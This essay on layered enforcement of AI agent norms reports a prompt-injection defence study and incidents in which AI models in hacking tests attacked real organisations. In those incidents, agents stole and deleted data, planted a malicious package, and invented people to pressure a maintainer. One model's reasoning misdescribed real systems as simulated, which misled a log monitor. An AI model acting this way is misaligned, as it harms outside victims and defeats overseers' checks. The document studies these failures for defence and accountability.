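*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared several places to put one norm, that an agent takes only the actions its user's request authorises. The researchers built 13 tasks with 12 mock tools. In the attack runs, a file, email or web page contained hidden instructions. A program judged every run by the agent's actions, without consulting any of the defences.

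Some defences tried to make the model ignore the instructions: a warning in the prompt, marks around untrusted text, and a detector made by prompting the same model to act as a classifier. The others were exact checks on tool calls, ranging from a list of permitted tools to a check that allowed only the actions each task needed. The strictest check also restricted outgoing messages after the agent had read confidential data.

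The researchers ran these defences on two small models with published weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each defence faced 156 attacks and 78 harmless tasks per model. In each pair of figures, the smaller model comes first:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86% | 50%, 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 55% | 59%, 100% |
| Marked text and detector | 10%, 0% | 37%, 100% |
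| List of permitted tools | 42%, 67% | 78%, 99% |
| Strictest check | 1%, 8% | 71%, 99% |
| Strictest check, marked text and detector | 0%, 0% | 44%, 100% |

The strictest check did not measurably reduce usefulness. It helped the smaller model finish more tasks, because without a check that model took unauthorised actions on its own in 40 per cent of the harmless runs. Adding the marks and detector to the check cut the smaller model's completion rate from 71 to 44 per cent. Each figure is based on only 78 tasks, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

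With the strictest check in place, the models still attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of runs. The few attacks that succeeded all involved the same task. The agent had permission to write a report, and the hidden instruction made it write something false, which no rule about who may write the report would catch.

The check's rates were low partly because its permissions matched the list that the judging program used. An operator's own rules will have gaps. The detector did better than the strictest check on the larger model, but the attackers used a fixed set of messages and didn't adapt to it. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers beat most of 12 recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

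The results on human approval come only from simulation. The simulated reviewer catches 90 per cent of violations at first, and fewer as her workload and the number of repeated requests grow. She faces a fully compromised model that tries every available attack. With approval as the only barrier, the model eventually got a severe action through in every run. It succeeded in 92.6 per cent of runs even when fatigue and repetition had no effect on the reviewer. A reviewer with an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each bad request has only about a 7 per cent chance of catching 25 in a row.

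Automatically refusing every approval request after the first in a run cut severe actions to 17.3 per cent, and allowing two requests gave 37.4 per cent. That limit is itself an exact check. Asking a person to approve severe actions added nothing behind the strictest check, which already blocked them all. Asking her to approve minor actions once the agent had read untrusted text did help. It cut the share of runs with a successful attack from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent, but added 0.57 approval requests per harmless task and lowered task completion by 0.8 percentage points.

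The simulation therefore supports using reviewers for questions that a check can't settle, such as whether a permitted report is true. But it assumes that reviewers can recognise a false report, which may require more information than an approval screen contains. Approval without a check also helped against milder threats, reducing successful attacks from 63 to 18 per cent when the simulated attacker had only one attempt.

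One of the simulation's predictions failed, which is a reason not to rely on its exact figures. It assumed that defences inside the model would wear down until persistent attackers always succeeded. From the tests with real models, the researchers estimated that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time against the prompt warning, but never against the larger model with marked text and the detector.

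### Placing the clinical-trial norm

The trial assistant's norm about reading and exporting records covers several decisions that need different facts. A reasonable placement would divide them like this:

| Decision | Main layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may open which records | Permission check and limited credentials | The check can consult the current staff list |
| Where an export may go | Allowlist and a machine with no internet route | The list is short and rarely changes |
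| Whether to export after reading an outside document | Data manager, behind the permission check | Somebody has to confirm that the coordinator wanted it |
| Whether a series of permitted lookups looks like snooping | Classifier, then a person reading the logs | Each lookup is acceptable by itself |
| How to respond when a tool refuses | System prompt | The firm will revise the wording often |
| How freely to discuss medical details | Model weights | Much of this happens in conversation, without a tool call |

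The permission check stops the curious coordinator and limits the nurse's broad question to her own hospital, and the allowlist blocks exports to outsiders. A hidden instruction could still cause an export to the safety physician, so the software holds that export and shows the data manager the coordinator's original request beside the file. If the data manager rejects an export, the software refuses any more in that session so that repeated requests don't wear her down.

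The physician who needs a record at three in the morning requires a deliberate exception. The firm could keep a separate list of on-call physicians and let each open one record at a time, without exporting it. The data manager would review every use the next morning. The firm would discover snooping by an on-call physician only afterwards, which it may accept because delaying access could harm a patient.

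If the staff database fails, the permission check should block ordinary requests. The emergency route could use the previous night's copy of the on-call list. A physician removed from the list that day would keep access until the next copy, so the firm would need a way to cancel individual accounts immediately.

Before relying on the new check, the firm should run it for a few weeks without letting it block anything and examine every call it would have refused. Some of these calls will be violations that the old arrangement missed. Others will come from legitimate staff who were left off the list, and the firm can add them before the check starts blocking calls.

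The prompt should keep its sentence about authorisation, because that sentence may prevent some violations if the software check fails. It should not include a claim that software will catch unauthorised calls, since someone might later remove the check and leave the claim in place.

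## Tracing a failure back to a layer

The system will sometimes violate a norm even when the operator has placed it carefully, and investigators may stop at the first fault they find. If the trial assistant sends a participant's record to a stranger, an engineer may find a gap in the export allowlist, close it and end the inquiry without asking why the model proposed the export or why the data manager approved it.

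A fuller inquiry has four steps:

1. State the norm that the system violated, as it stood at the time.
2. List the layers that should have enforced it.
3. Establish which of those layers were present and working.
4. Ask what information each working layer had, and what it did with it.

Suppose an engineer had switched off the allowlist for maintenance. The data manager's screen showed only a file name, while the model had both the coordinator's request and the letter containing the hidden instruction. The firm has to restore the allowlist, but it also needs a better approval screen and a model that is harder to mislead, because otherwise the next outage could cause the same leak.

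Logs show what each layer did, but not what would have happened under other conditions. To find that out, investigators have to replay the run with one thing changed.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered three of them on 30 July, and its longer assessment on 9 September added a fourth. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

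| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tried to reach its target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software | Uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
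| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down automatically | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped after recognising that the company was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident and could not end the task | Gained control of an outside machine and read one person's private details |

The violated norm was to attack only systems that belonged to the exercise. None of the prompts stated this norm, so the first step of the procedure reveals a fault.

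Isolation was the main layer that should have enforced the norm, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this one layer.

The system prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access instead of instructing it not to use the internet. A model that believes it has no internet access has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction would still apply if somebody misconfigured the network.

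Anthropic had turned off its cyber classifiers because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. It later ran Fable 5's classifiers on the logs of the first three incidents. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack, so they would have prevented the break-ins by stopping the tests altogether. When the classifiers scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each log, including many from before the model reached the internet. These classifiers detect hacking, which the tests required, so they could hardly have enforced a norm about whom to hack.

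The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's log looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted.

Human review came months late. The early Opus 4.6 run took place in January and the first of the others in April, but Anthropic didn't search its logs until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and quickly found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts. The fourth incident turned up in August, when staff were collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach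 by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor that reads logs afterwards would have raised an alert. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor caught the run only where the model had itself described the harm. A fault in the weights can therefore disable an unchanged monitor, so that both layers miss the same cases.

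### Why the diagnosis changed

That leaves the model weights. All the models in the July report had their usual safety training, and Anthropic at first thought they had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

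An innocent explanation was worth considering, because *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models, reviews ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign causes. But the July diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By the end of August it suspected two faults in the models as well as the operational failure, and in September it described these faults with more confidence. One was *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

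Some of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this after only 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies were asked directly whether the systems were real, while the original model often didn't address the question. But it left the question unaddressed after only 27 per cent of its actions. After the other 72 per cent, it described the output as part of a simulation.

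Anthropic also replayed the incident from chosen points after editing the model's most recent input. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays. These results are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis, because if a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

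The results for the other two models point to different repairs. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unedited replays, 23 per cent when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and none when the operator's prompt included the missing sentence forbidding it.

The research model's restraint was partly luck. Anthropic replayed its log from the point where the model had recognised a real company, allowing up to ten further actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so.

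A clear rule in the prompt might not have been enough for Mythos 5. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within scope immediately before the model's next turn, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 per cent. The real run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule in the prompt could have been much further back. However, these reminders came after the model had begun this course of action. A rule present from the start might have worked better, but the replays did not test that.

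Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, so the July report correctly identified what would have prevented them. But it wrongly treated the isolation failure as a nearly complete diagnosis. After isolation failed, the weights were the main remaining layer of protection, and they also failed in seven runs.

Those seven runs cannot show how often this would happen. In simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they said that the exercise was simulated. In simulated software and data work that Mythos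 5 could not finish within its sandbox, it also tried to get past the boundary in 59 per cent of runs.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check that incident. It has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation. In October, METR separately released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and did not have the wider access.

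### The British incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident without a broken network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises on seven models in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

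In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. The sandbox protected AISI's internal systems throughout, but it wasn't designed to protect other people on the internet.

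The prompt again did not forbid what the agents did. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake only partly explains the misbehavior.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four Claude incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures, because one company had built all the exercises. The shared supplier explains why the same opening kept appearing, but not why Mythos 5 behaved so similarly in AISI's environment, where the internet connection was intentional.

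AISI's researchers also reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic about the weights after recreating the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

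Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their models to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, the common factor was a lack of monitoring. He identified the missing layer well, but better monitoring would have limited the damage without changing what the models attempted.

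### Did the model "go rogue"?

Two accounts of the AISI incident name different actors. The security writer Bruce Schneier titled his post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), while Willison (2026) wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies".

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that describing failure as something the model does hides people's decisions. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish, and the laws that build on them, tend to describe failure this way, for example as a model evading control or undermining its safeguards. In Singhal's account, the model's judgment is delegated, in Latour's sense, by the people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its constitution. Other people set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround the model.

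A model that "goes rogue" has broken a rule that people set, in a situation they did not foresee. Another policy might permit the same behaviour, so being rogue is not a property of the model itself. Singhal concludes that the phrase presents "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine". Blame then falls on the model instead of the people behind it. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a human operator is blamed for an automated system's failure.

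The *conscience fallacy* is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Singhal warns that this belief gives false assurance, because a model can judge only what reaches it and cannot establish what a user intends or what other software will do with its output. Singhal also warns that it can lead developers to answer each failure by changing the model again, without recording the decisions that contributed to the failure.

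The security tests support much of this. The models were assigned to break into a fictional company, but nobody had told them where the boundary lay between that and breaking into a real one, which was a violation. People also decided to run the tests without classifiers and to read only a sample of most transcripts. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

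The fault in the weights also traces back to a decision by Anthropic, which a report saying only that "the model ignored the evidence" would omit. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other was not, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the chosen version.

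But the incidents also expose a weakness in the argument. Anthropic's first diagnosis emphasised a human configuration mistake and largely cleared the models, which is nearly the opposite of the error Singhal describes. Investigators found the remaining fault by studying what the models did. In the simulated exercises, the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The models faced the same kind of scenario, so the designers' choices can't explain most of that difference.

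Singhal could reply that the people who trained the models account for the failure. That is probably true in a loose sense, but nobody decided that Mythos 5 should explain away evidence. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in the model's training and found none. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. Singhal accepts that training transforms the judgments it receives and sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated, as happened when narrow training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious. Such a failure is hard to call borrowed judgment, because none of the contributors held that judgment.

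Singhal's argument works better as a claim about accountability than as a method of diagnosis. Singhal accepts that a model can cause harm, even autonomously, without being the sole author of its actions, and holds that only people and institutions can be accountable for that harm. An investigator can agree and still need to know whether the weights would fail again in a sealed environment.

Singhal thinks the strongest objection is that developers' frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and assign responsibility within the company, so it is reasonable to begin with the model. Singhal agrees that this is a reasonable starting point but says practice is moving beyond it, citing OpenAI's recent account of safeguards from training to release. Singhal also accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, and leaves open how well they work. But Singhal replies that developers still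 choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate.

That reply is somewhat persuasive because Anthropic wrote both diagnoses. Anthropic also revised the first one against its own interest, which shows that a company can correct itself, though it may not always do so.

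One of Singhal's remedies would hold developers that keep their methods closed accountable for every reported effect of their models unless they could show that the model was not responsible. This fits badly with the rest of Singhal's argument, which starts from the idea that everyone involved shares responsibility. If the trial firm forgot to install a permission check, the developer might have to answer for the leak.

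### What an incident report should record

Singhal's most useful proposal for investigators is that reports should ask "who decided, not only what the model did". Applied to each layer, it gives a report two things to record:

| Layer | What it did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exact version and safety training; what the model proposed; how it behaved in replays with edited evidence | Who chose this version, and which test results they had |
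| System prompt | Full text that reached the model, including false statements and missing limits | Who wrote it and who reviewed it |
| Classifiers and account controls | Which were on and how they scored each step; how those that were off score the log afterwards | Who turned any of them off, and for what purpose |
| Tool permissions and isolation | Which connections and credentials actually worked, and when someone last tested them | Who was responsible for checking them, at each company involved |
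| Human review | What reviewers could see; the times of the first alert, the first response and the stop | Who decided how much to review, and how soon |

The report should begin with the norm and identify where, if anywhere, someone had written it down. It should also distinguish a layer that someone switched off from one that malfunctioned, because the first calls for reviewing the decision and the second for repairing the layer.

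Investigators can complete the table only if the evidence has been kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal, advises teams to preserve evidence before they interpret it, so that a preferred explanation does not become the official one. For replays, the developer also has to keep the model version involved, even after replacing it in its products.

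A report should date its diagnosis and list the questions it leaves open. If the diagnosis changes, the old version should stay available beside the new one, with the evidence for the change. Readers of Anthropic's July report could then see that the reassuring detail that the research model had stopped by itself rested on a single run.
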